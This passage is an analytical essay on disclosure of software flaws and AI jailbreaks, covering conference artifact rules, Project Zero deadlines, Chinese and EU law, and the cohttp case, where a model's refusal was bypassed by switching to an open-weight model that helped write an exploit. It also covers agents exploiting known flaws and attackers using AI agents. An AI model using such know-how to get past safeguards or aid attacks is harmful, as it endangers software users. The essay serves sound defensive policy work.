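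USENIX's 2026 rules made an exception for attacks. Authors could withhold artifacts to stop people from using them "before defenses are deployed", but they had to explain why. If reviewers rejected the explanation, authors had to share the material or lose their place at the conference. USENIX recommended putting the sensitive artifacts in a repository where readers must request access and making the rest public. Authors who also restricted harmless material could have their acceptance withdrawn.

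The wording of the exception suits ordinary software, where a patch eventually removes the reason for secrecy. It suits jailbreaks less well because there may never be a complete defence, and for an open-weight model nobody can add one to every copy. In the call for the 2027 conference, USENIX lists "adversarial risk" as a reason not to share, without saying when the risk might end. That fits AI models better but also makes it easier to withhold material indefinitely.

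The 2027 rules also made the ethics appendix voluntary, though strongly encouraged, and kept the open-science appendix compulsory. Authors must explain why they are withholding code but need not discuss what might happen if they release it. Reviewers will still consider the ethics of every paper and can reject one on those grounds, so the change may make little difference to obviously dangerous work. It could matter more for a routine-looking jailbreak paper whose authors had not considered misuse.

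USENIX has a good way to check secret attacks. In 2026, authors who could not publish their artifacts could still send them to an evaluation committee, whose members would run the material in confidence and award a badge if it worked or reproduced the paper's results. Readers get an independent verdict without seeing the attack. MLCommons could use a similar procedure, although checking eight models and thousands of responses would take far more effort than checking that one program runs.

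Under the 2026 ethics guidelines, researchers were also expected to report vulnerabilities to the responsible parties as soon as they found them, and reviewers could reject papers whose authors had waited without a convincing reason. This is much stricter than the practice Lent and colleagues found in language-technology research. ACM CCS, another large security conference, referred its 2026 authors to the same ethics policy.

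USENIX also told authors not to rely on precedent, because a procedure that was ethical in an earlier paper may no longer be ethical if technology has changed. The guidelines do not mention agents that turn papers into code, but these agents are a clear example of such a change. An author who publishes the method and withholds the code because careful researchers did so in 2020 would have to justify that choice again.

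NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, relies more on its authors' judgement. In its code of ethics, it asks them to be open about the foreseeable consequences of their work and to consider whether it could create security vulnerabilities. A paper that raises concerns can go to a second group of reviewers who specialise in ethics (NeurIPS, 2026), much as the Partnership on AI had recommended, but only the ordinary reviewing committee decides whether to accept it. ICML asks authors for a statement about the impact of their work, which can be as short as the single paragraph on misuse in *Jailbreak Foundry*.

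Benchmarks at NeurIPS face a stronger push towards openness. The 2026 NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets required any datasets and code by the same May deadline as the full paper. Reviewers must keep what they receive private, and the main NeurIPS handbook forbids them to share submitted code with anyone else or with an unapproved language model. The rule on language models makes sense for attack research, because a reviewer who pastes an unpublished exploit into a chatbot discloses it to the company that runs the chatbot.

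The main weakness of these rules is that their explicit exceptions cover artifacts but not the paper itself. USENIX requires every paper to make sense without its optional appendices, so an author allowed to withhold a program must still describe the method well enough to convince a reviewer. For a simple jailbreak, an agent may need only that description to run the attack.

USENIX lets authors request an embargo until the conference opens, which in 2026 could have kept a paper accepted in the first round private from about January to August. According to the 2026 guidelines, the most ethical course is sometimes not to publish at all. A researcher who wants to publish a finding but permanently leave out part of the method has few options between these two.

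### Reporting flaws to developers

Researchers can also take an attack straight to the developer, and some companies pay for this through bug bounties. When OpenAI invited researchers in 2025 to break the biology safeguards of its ChatGPT agent, it required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. This gives the developer a working attack and time to respond, while keeping the attack from everyone else. But unless such an agreement has an end date, the company alone decides whether the public ever hears about the problem.

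Developers also often restrict bounties to security flaws and leave out problems of safety and trustworthiness, according to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025). Many companies offer only an email address for reports, and their terms of service may forbid techniques that researchers need, such as reverse engineering. As a result, some researchers report nothing and others tell only one developer, although the same flaw often affects several companies' models.

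The 34-author proposal that Longpre and Appel summarise would change this in three ways. Researchers would use a standard form to identify the system, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and give figures on how often it occurs. Developers would accept reports on a wider range of flaws and promise not to sue researchers who had followed their testing rules. A new coordination centre would pass each report to everyone who needed to act on it, including other developers, sites that host models and companies that build products on them.

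The public would hear about a flaw only after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the length of the delay and consider requests for more time, so a single company could not keep a flaw secret just by asking. Software researchers handle flaws that affect many products in a similar way. This approach would also suit a redacted paper, because developers would have the details they needed even if the published version left some out.

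Distributing a report widely makes a leak more likely, though, and a report that explains how to reproduce a jailbreak is itself a working attack. The centre would have to decide whether a small company that uses someone else's model needs the prompt or only a warning. Delays are also harder to set for AI models than for software, because the details of a jailbreak that nobody can fix may be just as dangerous when the deadline passes.

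The disclosure statement in *ADVERSA* illustrates what happens without a shared system. The paper's sole author, an independent researcher, tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and withheld the successful prompts. The author told none of the companies before publishing, reasoning that the general approach was well known and that the tests had found no new technical vulnerability. However, the paper lists the model the author trained to write such prompts among its released tools. Anyone who can run that model can try to produce new versions of the withheld prompts, but the companies have to ask for the originals.

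## Google Project Zero and the 90-day deadline

The idea of a centre that coordinates reports of AI flaws comes from software security, where researchers and companies argued for about two decades over when to publish flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software from Google and other companies, had a large influence on that debate. It reports each flaw privately and publishes the details after 90 days, even if no fix exists. In November 2026 it announced that it would shorten this deadline to 30 days by 2028.

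In the 1990s, someone who found a software flaw could report it to CERT, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT contacted the vendor and later published an advisory with a link to any patch. The alternative was full disclosure, which meant posting the full details to a public mailing list such as Bugtraq, sometimes with exploit code and before a patch existed. Supporters of full disclosure said it pushed vendors to act, and opponents said it left users defenceless.

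In 2000 CERT adopted a compromise, publishing vulnerabilities after 45 days whether or not the vendor had fixed them. Economists later gave this some theoretical support. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) describes an earlier model in which the best policy for society was to give the vendor a limited time before disclosure, and to shorten it if the vendor needed hurrying. This was better than either secrecy or instant disclosure.

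### How coordinated disclosure works

Most of the industry settled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which usually goes like this:

1. The researcher privately sends the vendor a technical description of the flaw, often with a small program that demonstrates it.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw, then writes and tests a fix.
3. Meanwhile, everyone who knows about the flaw observes an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy.
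4. The vendor releases the fix with an advisory, which tells users which versions have the flaw and how serious it is.
5. The researcher publishes the technical details, either straight away or once users have had time to install the fix.

Originally the vendor decided when the embargo on a flaw's details would end. Google's researchers worked this way for more than a decade before Project Zero existed. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed. A vendor had little reason to hurry if it believed that only the researcher also knew about the flaw, but attackers were often finding the same flaws independently.

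Vendors did much better with a deadline. Between February 2015 and July 2025, they fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60, about 3%, without a patch. It extended its deadlines in only ten cases, including Spectre and Meltdown (216 days), two flaws in processor design.

These figures come from Project Zero itself and have no comparison group. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors fixed the bugs it reported before bugs reported without a deadline, so some of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for other researchers' bugs. But the difference from fixes that took over six months is large, and one vendor's response time fell by 40% over seven years.

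Project Zero's defence of publishing unfixed flaws depends on how rarely it does so. Project Zero also argues that a typical report covers only one of the chain of flaws that a real attack needs, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have found another way in. This is the same reasoning as Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", and it depends on few people having that skill.

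### One flaw on the calendar

Project Zero has changed its rule several times. At first it could publish as soon as a fix came out. Willis (2020) announced a one-year trial in which it would wait the full 90 days, even if the fix came early. Willis (2021) then introduced the 90+30 rule, which gives the vendor 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor meets that deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix.

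A flaw in Oracle's VirtualBox, a program that runs one operating system inside another, shows how this works. The report and fix dates come from Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of its reports, and the other dates follow from the rules.

| Day | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 August | Project Zero reports the flaw to Oracle |
| About 7 | About 17 August | Under the 2025 trial, Project Zero announces that it has reported a flaw |
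| 36 | 15 September | Oracle releases a fix |
| 66 | 15 October | Project Zero can publish the details |
| 90 | 8 November | Project Zero would have published if there had been no fix |

Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor that needs slightly longer than 90 days can ask for a grace period. If it releases a fix by day 104, Project Zero publishes the details on day 120. When attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor gets 7 days instead of 90.

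Project Zero introduced the early announcement in July 2025. Willis explained that it would list the vendor, product, report date and deadline, but no technical details. It was meant for companies that build on other companies' software. For example, a chip maker might fix its driver, but phone users don't get the fix until phone makers include it in their own updates. With early notice, the phone makers know to ask the chip maker about a fix.

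Willis expected this to give attackers no material help, since everyone knows that complex software has flaws. That was reasonable when an expert needed weeks to search a named component. It is less reasonable now that Project Zero, using AI, finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year.

AI was also the reason for the newest rule. On 13 November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would publish each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. The deadline is 90 days for now, 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy.

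At first, the change can delay publication. Under the new 90-day rule, Project Zero would have published the details of the VirtualBox flaw on 8 November, 24 days later than under 90+30. But the change immediately simplifies the process, because it spares Project Zero from negotiating with vendors about whether each flaw counts as fixed. Under the far more demanding 30-day rule, Project Zero would have published the details on 9 September, six days before Oracle's fix.

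Other vendors besides Oracle would miss it too. By 3 November, the list for 2026 contained 57 closed reports. Vendors had closed 54 of them within 90 days and 36 within 60, but only 19 within 30. Six more flaws had passed their deadlines without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Project Zero is shortening the deadline in stages because vendors said a sudden cut could expose users, pull effort away from more serious flaws, or lead some companies to stop trying to meet the deadline.

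### Does disclosure make vendors faster?

Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang studied how vendors responded to flaws recorded by CERT and the company SecurityFocus in the early 2000s. They concluded that disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner. In the 2010 published version, a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the flaw was public.

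Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) analyzed the same data and concluded that, after adjusting for severity and other differences, private disclosure delayed patches by 35% on average. The delay was much larger for minor flaws than for serious ones. In the post's plot of the unadjusted data, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones, possibly because researchers tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fixed those first.

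That adjustment is weak support. The model explains little of the variation, and its printed coefficients seem to imply the opposite, since a positive value for private disclosure in this kind of model should mean that patches came sooner. The original study remains the better evidence, but it describes vendors from more than twenty years ago, many of which had no routine for handling reports.

### Does publication bring more attacks?

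In a 2006 study of attackers, Arora and colleagues used records from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. They matched the recorded attacks to 328 randomly chosen flaws during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003.

Publishing a flaw without a patch added about 0.74 attacks per computer per day, compared with keeping it secret. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by about 0.48 per computer per day. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch was available and 40 days when it was not, which suggests that attackers were learning from patches long before AI could help them.

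However, only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, and another calculation in the same paper shows attacks rising after a patch for a known flaw. The study found no significant effect from public exploit code, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

A much bigger study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2015), compared flaws that researchers had disclosed fully with flaws that went through a limited process. It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, as Ransbotham and Mitra explained in an article for LSE Business Review. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more firms, but the attacks also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same.

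Ransbotham and Mitra think the attacks ended early because defenders put protections in place faster. If so, full disclosure is worst for organisations that are slow to protect themselves, since they face the early attacks without protection. The effect was also larger when researchers were reporting many flaws at once, which is worrying now that AI is increasing the number of reports. Nobody has repeated the study under these conditions, though.

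Exploit code has the strongest association with attacks. *Prioritization to Prediction*, an early report by the security research firm Cyentia Institute for Kenna Security, which sells software for managing security flaws, found that attackers were seven times as likely to exploit a flaw when exploit code existed for it. Detected attacks rose fivefold when the code was released.

Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021) covered almost 60,000 flaws from 2017 to 2020 and data from nearly 500 organisations. Among flaws that attackers used, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity, spread across six times as many organisations. Some of these flaws would have attracted many attacks even without public code, because researchers and attackers are both drawn to flaws that are easy to exploit in popular software.

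The same volume compared exploit code released before a patch with exploit code released afterwards. When the code came before the patch, attacks began an average of 98 days earlier and organisations took 63 days to fix the flaw, compared with 53 when the patch came first. The Cyentia Institute concluded that early release harms defenders and said it had ruled out every other explanation.

That conclusion is too strong. The study measured the 98 days from the release of the patch, so a late patch would make attacks look early even if the code had no effect. The 63 and 53 days describe how fast organisations dealt with flaws, not how fast vendors wrote patches, so they do not show whether early code puts pressure on vendors. Still, the study found no sign that releasing code before a patch helped defenders. Together with the honeypot results, this supports giving vendors some time before publication.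 None of these studies can show whether vendors should get 90 days or 30.

### What the law requires

Project Zero's deadlines have no legal force. In iTnews' *Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*, security consultant Lee Barney welcomed the 2025 trial but said lasting change would require stronger regulation. China and the European Union already regulate the handling of flaws, in very different ways.

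Under Chinese rules that took effect in September 2021, vendors of network products must report a security flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. Researchers may not publish details before the vendor offers a fix, unless they and the vendor have agreed that early publication is necessary and the authorities have assessed it. They also may not release programs made to exploit flaws in harmful ways, or give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the vendor.

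A researcher in China therefore cannot simply set a 90-day deadline and publish when it expires. The rules also give the state early knowledge of flaws that it could use for spying. Microsoft's 2022 *Digital Defense Report* linked the reporting duty to an increase in Chinese state hackers' use of previously unknown flaws. An Alibaba Cloud employee found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source software, and told its maintainers in late 2021. The ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

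The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts its duties on manufacturers and leaves researchers free to publish. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty doesn't cover flaws that nobody is known to be exploiting, so most of Project Zero's reports would not trigger it.

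From December 2027 the act will also require manufacturers to have a policy for coordinated disclosure and to publish information about flaws they have fixed. This makes parts of the existing custom compulsory in the EU. Under China's law, researchers can no longer decide for themselves whether to publish an unfixed flaw. Both laws increase the number of people who learn of some flaws before the public does, which makes leaks more likely.

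### Can a developer patch a jailbreak?

Coordinated disclosure requires a vendor to notify, a specific flaw to report, a fix the vendor can ship, and users who install it. Ordinary software often doesn't meet the last condition. Project Zero could give a date when the fix had reached at least one user's device for only 11 of the 57 closed reports on its 2026 list. Jailbreaks have different problems, depending on whether the developer hosts the model or lets people download it.

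A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and people use it over the internet. The researcher knows whom to tell, though often more than one company needs the report. Fixes are easier to install than for most software, because the developer makes a change once and everyone who uses that model gets it. Attackers also cannot download the patch and study it. The main gap is older models that the developer keeps running for customers who have built products on them.

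The flaw behind a jailbreak is harder to identify than a software bug. A software report can usually point to faulty code, and the vendor can test whether a patch corrects it. A jailbreak exploits something the model learned in training, and the reported prompt may be one of thousands that would work. The developer can block that prompt, filter the model's answers or retrain the model. These measures can stop a well-known jailbreak, as OpenAI's probably did with the handwritten one in *JailbreakBench*, but a reworded version may still work, and stricter filters block more requests that are harmless. The developer can often show that a fix has lowered a jailbreak's success rate, but seldom that it has removed the flaw.

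Project Zero's newest rule avoids part of this difficulty because its deadline no longer depends on agreement that a flaw is fixed. A researcher could give a developer 60 days, test the jailbreak again and publish the success rates from both tests. Publishing the prompt at the deadline is harder to justify. Project Zero could accept the risk because only about 3% of the flaws it reported were still unfixed when it published them. If half of jailbreaks still worked at the deadline, researchers following the same policy would regularly publish working attacks.

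The developer of an open-weight model can train a safer version but cannot make anyone use it. People who install a software patch are usually protecting themselves, but someone running a downloaded model may be the attacker, who would want to keep the vulnerable copy. A skilled attacker can also remove the safeguards by training the model further, so a jailbreak adds little to what that attacker can already do.

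An embargo can still help companies that offer services based on an open-weight model, because they can add their own filters, but the developer may not know who all of these companies are. An embargo also does nothing about people who can paste a prompt into a downloaded model but could not retrain it, because the prompt would keep working for as long as anyone kept a copy of the model.

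## The cohttp flaw: when a hint is enough for an exploit

An embargo on a software flaw protects users only while outsiders know too little to find the flaw themselves. In August 2026, a case involving cohttp, a free library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml, suggested that outsiders may now need to know very little. Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the library, described the case in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (2026). The flaw could let a visitor reach files outside the folder the site's owner meant to share.

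| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| The week before 22 August | Madhavapeddy received a private report of the flaw through Jane Street, a trading firm. The finder had used Claude Fable, an Anthropic model. |
| Before studying the patch in detail | Madhavapeddy asked Fable to look for problems of the same type in the affected code, and it refused. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, agreed and found several related flaws. Madhavapeddy's agent wrote a working exploit in under a minute. |
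| After discussing fixes with the reporter | Madhavapeddy opened the fix in cohttp's public code repository so that more people could check it. |
| About ten minutes later | Madhavapeddy's own website began receiving requests that matched the flaw. |
| 22 August | Madhavapeddy released the fixed version and published the account. |

Maintainers normally keep such a fix private until the release, but Madhavapeddy made it public earlier, expecting the review to take a few days. Until recently, that was fairly safe for a small project, because few people would notice the change and fewer would work out how to exploit the flaw.

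### Who sent the probes?

Madhavapeddy saw the requests in the server's logs and recognised the pattern. That automated programs watch public repositories and turn fixes into attacks is a reasonable inference given the timing, but people scan the web for this common type of flaw all the time, so some matching requests might have arrived that day anyway. A count of similar requests from the days before the fix would help to show whether the fix prompted these.

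Logs of this kind also don't show whether the sender was a criminal, a security company or a curious researcher, or whether an AI model wrote the requests. A person could have read the fix and attacked a flaw this simple with an ordinary script.

The probes are weak evidence that a hint is enough, since whoever sent them may have had access to the whole fix. Madhavapeddy's own test is better evidence, because the agent worked from a rough description. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, summarised the test as showing that a "mere rumor" is enough for an agent to find an exploit. But Madhavapeddy knew which code was affected and what type of flaw to look for, which is much more than a rumour. By comparison, Project Zero's early announcements name only the vendor and the product.

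The test also had no control run, with the same agent and code but no hint, to show how much the hint helped. The agent might have found the related flaws anyway, in which case the embargo was protecting even less than Madhavapeddy thought.

### Controlling models instead of papers

If agents can turn a hint into an exploit, one alternative to withholding the hint is to control the agents. The company that runs a model can make it refuse to look for flaws, or let only people it has vetted use it for that. This has advantages over withholding papers. Anyone can read a published paper, but a company can treat a maintainer and a stranger differently, change its rules later and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Refusals also apply to hints in papers published years ago, which can no longer be withheld.

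In the cohttp case, the control stopped a defender. Madhavapeddy was responsible for fixing the code but had no access to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations its strongest models for defensive work. Switching to DeepSeek got around the block, and an attacker could have switched just as easily. It is unclear why Fable had helped the person who found the original flaw. That person may have had special access or asked in a way that didn't trigger the block.

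Refusals by the leading companies can therefore only prevent attacks that are too hard for freely available models. They may still be worth having for difficult flaws, because they give defenders time until an open-weight model catches up.

Attackers use the leading companies' products too. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports on four attackers whom the security company CrowdStrike traced between May and August 2026. CrowdStrike named Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running agents, in all four cases. One attacker broke into at least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina, using one agent to choose tasks and another to carry them out.

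CrowdStrike could study these attackers because each had left their agent software in a folder that anyone could open. This sample would miss more careful attackers, so it is weak evidence of how many people get past the controls or which models they prefer. But the controls did not stop these four from using the product.

Jailbreak research further complicates this alternative, because a refusal protects people only if users cannot talk the model out of it, and a published jailbreak can teach them how. Even when the answers in a jailbreak paper are harmless, the paper might therefore make other attack papers more dangerous to publish, which is a reason to tell the developer before publishing.

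The relevant model for someone deciding what to publish is the most capable one that will do the work, either because it has no safeguards or because people know how to defeat them. A refusal from one company's model is not evidence that a text is safe.

### What a description was worth in 2024

The clearest measurement of what a hint adds comes from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), in which Richard Fang and colleagues gave an agent 15 real software flaws to attack. (This Fang is not the Zhicheng Fang of *Jailbreak Foundry*.) "One-day" flaws are public, but some users have not yet patched them. The 15 affected websites, Python packages and container management software. The team took them from CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, and from well-cited papers, and left out flaws in closed-source software that it could not reproduce.

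An agent built on GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when given the catalogue's description of each, but only one (7%) without the descriptions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), which recounts the experiment, notes that GPT-3.5, the open-source models of the time and commercial scanning tools exploited none.

The gap suggests that GPT-4 struggled mainly with finding flaws and could exploit one fairly easily once someone had pointed it out. A catalogue description is usually a short paragraph, far less than a research paper, and sits only at the second level of the ladder of release. An author who published only that much, believing it was cautious, would still have given this agent nearly all the help it needed.

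Fifteen flaws is a small sample, though, and one more success without a description would have doubled that rate. The researchers also included only flaws they could reproduce themselves, which probably excluded some of the most awkward ones.

Later results were mixed. According to the survey, a follow-up by the same group used teams of agents that shared what they learned and exploited flaws nobody had told them about. On *CVE-Bench* (2025), a set of real flaws in web applications, agents still failed on most of them, and did worse without descriptions. In one of those tests, an agent given a description of one flaw found and used a different one in the same application. Similarly, a hint about one flaw in cohttp led to several others.

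By 2026 agents were finding serious flaws without a description. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the example of a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an agent from Hacktron AI discovered autonomously. The original cohttp report also came from a person using a model to search for unknown flaws. GPT-4's 7% therefore doesn't indicate what an attacker can do now.

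Withholding a description protects people less as agents get better at rediscovering the details themselves. If a newer agent exploited 95% of a set of flaws with descriptions and 60% without, the description would add 35 percentage points, down from 80 in 2024, even though the attacks would be much more dangerous than they were then.

Even then, a description would have some value to attackers. Searching costs money, and attackers can all learn from an advisory, at the same time, which of thousands of programs to examine that day. Repeating the 2024 experiment could show how much a description still helps, but it would need new flaws, since exploits for the old ones are probably in the training data of today's models.

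### How fast attackers move

One ten-minute incident cannot show how quickly attackers usually act. The most often quoted figure for this is time-to-exploit, from Google's incident-response company Mandiant. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* explains it as the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack. The number is negative for a flaw that attackers used before the patch came out.

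| Period | Average time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit* gives the two oldest figures, and Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the two newest. Madhavapeddy cites the last figure as evidence that embargoes no longer work, but it doesn't measure whether they work.

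The average combines zero-day attacks, which come before the patch, with n-day attacks, which come after it. Zero-day attackers usually didn't learn about the flaw from the patch or its advisory, so the attacks that pull the average below zero mostly don't depend on the official publication. A larger share of zero-days can also lower the average even if nobody gets faster at reading patches. Mandiant's 2023 figure covered 138 flaws, of which 97 (70%) were zero-days, up from a little over 60% in earlier years. Mandiant gave this shift as one reason the average fell.

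An average of −7 days can also include flaws that users have time to patch. For example, attackers might have used seven flaws 20 days before their patches came out and three about 23 days after. For those three, the delay before the attack would still matter a great deal.

The dates are rough too. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant: 70% of Exploited Vulnerabilities in 2023 Were Zero-Days* notes that victims often don't disclose when an attack began, or give only the month or quarter. The most recent year may also look faster than it was, because a 2026 figure cannot include a 2025 flaw that nobody attacks until 2027. The measure also leaves out flaws that attackers never use. Of the 2023 flaws with public exploit code or a public demonstration, 72% had no known attacks.

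AI cannot explain most of the fall, because the average had already dropped from 63 days to 5 by 2023, before agents could do much of this work. Mandiant said in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that it did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most successful intrusions still came from human and organisational failures.

Newer figures separate zero-days from n-days. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, reports that attackers were exploiting about 18 flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, although there were 22 in August alone. That leaves about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026, so attacks that could draw on a published patch or description nearly tripled. Compared with the −7 days figure, this is much better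 evidence that publication has become more useful to attackers.

It still doesn't establish that AI was the cause. Greig (2026), in The Record's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reported that Google said only that it was "possible" that attackers were using AI to analyse patches and advisories. Attackers also had more flaws to choose from, because monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. They exploited well under 1% of the disclosed flaws.

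The BeyondTrust flaw shows how hard it is to tell whether attackers used AI to write an exploit. One group was using the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more within a week. An AI agent had found the flaw, but that isn't evidence of how the attackers wrote their exploits. Google has sometimes been able to tell from the code. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that a criminal group had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The signs included textbook formatting and a made-up severity score, which an attacker could easily remove.

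Some cases are closer to what happened with cohttp. Madhavapeddy cites a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, for which the first attempted attack came nine hours after the advisory, although nobody had published an exploit. For Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, it took 20 hours. In the honeypot study from 2002 and 2003, the first attack on a newly published flaw with a patch came after 16 days on average. The samples differ too much for a proper comparison, but an attack within hours, from text alone, is now clearly possible.

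In the third quarter of 2026, attackers took three days on average to exploit the severe flaws that Rapid7 tracked. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI appeared in only 8% of Rapid7's incidents. The true share could be higher, since victims see the attack but not how the attacker prepared it. Rapid7 concluded that attackers were adopting agents more slowly than the technology would allow. But in November, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) described attack software that exploited patched flaws with no human input.

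### Is the embargo dead?

By May 2026 some security researchers were saying that the 90-day deadline was obsolete, partly because people now so often find the same flaw. One bug hunter reported a serious payment flaw to a company in late April and learned that ten others had reported it since March. Still more people may have found it without reporting it, and a 90-day wait would give them longer to use it. The same bug hunter used AI to turn published patches into a working exploit in about half an hour, though the exploit could only crash a program. These researchers think companies should put other work aside and fix a critical flaw as soon as they hear of it.

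The same researchers point to a pair of flaws in Linux. On 7 May the finder and the companies that distribute Linux agreed on a five-day embargo. Within hours an outsider had published details of one flaw. The finder then released everything, including a working exploit, before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft saw limited attacks within a day. But the finder had already submitted patches in public, as Madhavapeddy later did with cohttp. Both cases are stronger evidence against developing fixes in public than against keeping flaws secret.

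Others still defend embargoes. Fox (2026), writing for the software company Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust. Space Rogue (2026) defends embargoes more heatedly in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research*. Space Rogue works for the security company Semgrep, which had a day's warning of a serious flaw and used it to prepare protections for its customers. Another company then published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch.

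Something similar had happened in October with a flaw in PHP, a language many websites run on. The PHP Foundation said the company Chainguard had published software containing the fixes more than six hours before the agreed release. Attackers could have studied the fixes while most PHP users were waiting for them.

Six hours would have mattered less when an expert needed days to work out an exploit from a patch. Now that an agent may need only minutes, an early release can expose everyone who is still waiting. Faster attackers are therefore a reason to keep embargoes short and to make sure everyone ends them at the same time.

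Space Rogue has supported full disclosure for decades and accepts that researchers may break an embargo when attackers are already using the flaw or the vendor is hiding it. A researcher who dislikes the terms can also refuse them at the start. Space Rogue objects to a company accepting early access and then publishing for the attention. However, Semgrep itself benefits from early access, and an embargo always protects some people before others. When researchers disclosed the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, some organisations had advance warning but major Linux distributors did not.

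The two sides disagree less than you would think from their slogans. A 90-day deadline limits how long a vendor can take, while an embargo can cover just the day between finishing a patch and releasing it. Someone could reasonably believe both that 90 days is far too long and that the last day of secrecy is more valuable than ever. The cohttp case fits that position well, since a private review followed by an immediate release would have denied the ten-minute attackers, if they were attackers, their head start.

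But shorter deadlines don't help if nobody can meet them. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, a May 2026 paper that Madhavapeddy quotes at length, Pesoli and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is now how fast defenders can fix flaws. Models can search for flaws and draft reports cheaply, but a person still has to check each report, decide how urgent it is, and release a fix that works. Pesoli and colleagues propose using AI to help with that work and to remove old weaknesses before attackers reach them.

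This diagnosis is the most useful of the three because it explains why the other two sides are each partly right. Waiting is more dangerous than it was, but vendors receiving twice as many reports cannot simply work faster. They already take more than 30 days to deal with most of Project Zero's reports. Madhavapeddy says open-source projects have the same problem, because maintainers often lack access to the strongest models and because writing a fix that breaks nothing else is more work than writing an exploit.

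A reader commenting on Schneier's post listed Madhavapeddy's proposals as private development, continuous releases and "virtual patching", in which a network company blocks attacks on a flaw until sites install the fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, want to handle security reports more openly, hoping that outsiders will catch mistakes in the fixes before a release. That makes sense for minor flaws, where a bad fix may be a bigger risk than an early attack, but the cohttp case suggests that outsiders could be exploiting serious ones within minutes.

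Large companies can get fixes to users more easily. Google, for example, can send small updates directly to Chrome users before attackers have had long to study the fix. The maintainers of cohttp can publish a new version, but they don't control the programs that contain the old one. Halving their deadline would do little for those programs' users unless someone also helped to write, test and distribute the fixes.

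## The H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Virologists were arguing about whether to publish methods long before AI agents could read them. In 2011 two groups made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use to predict how a virus will behave in people. Ron Fouchier led one group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. That December a US advisory board recommended removing the methods from both groups' papers, but by the end of June 2012 both papers had been published with their methods.

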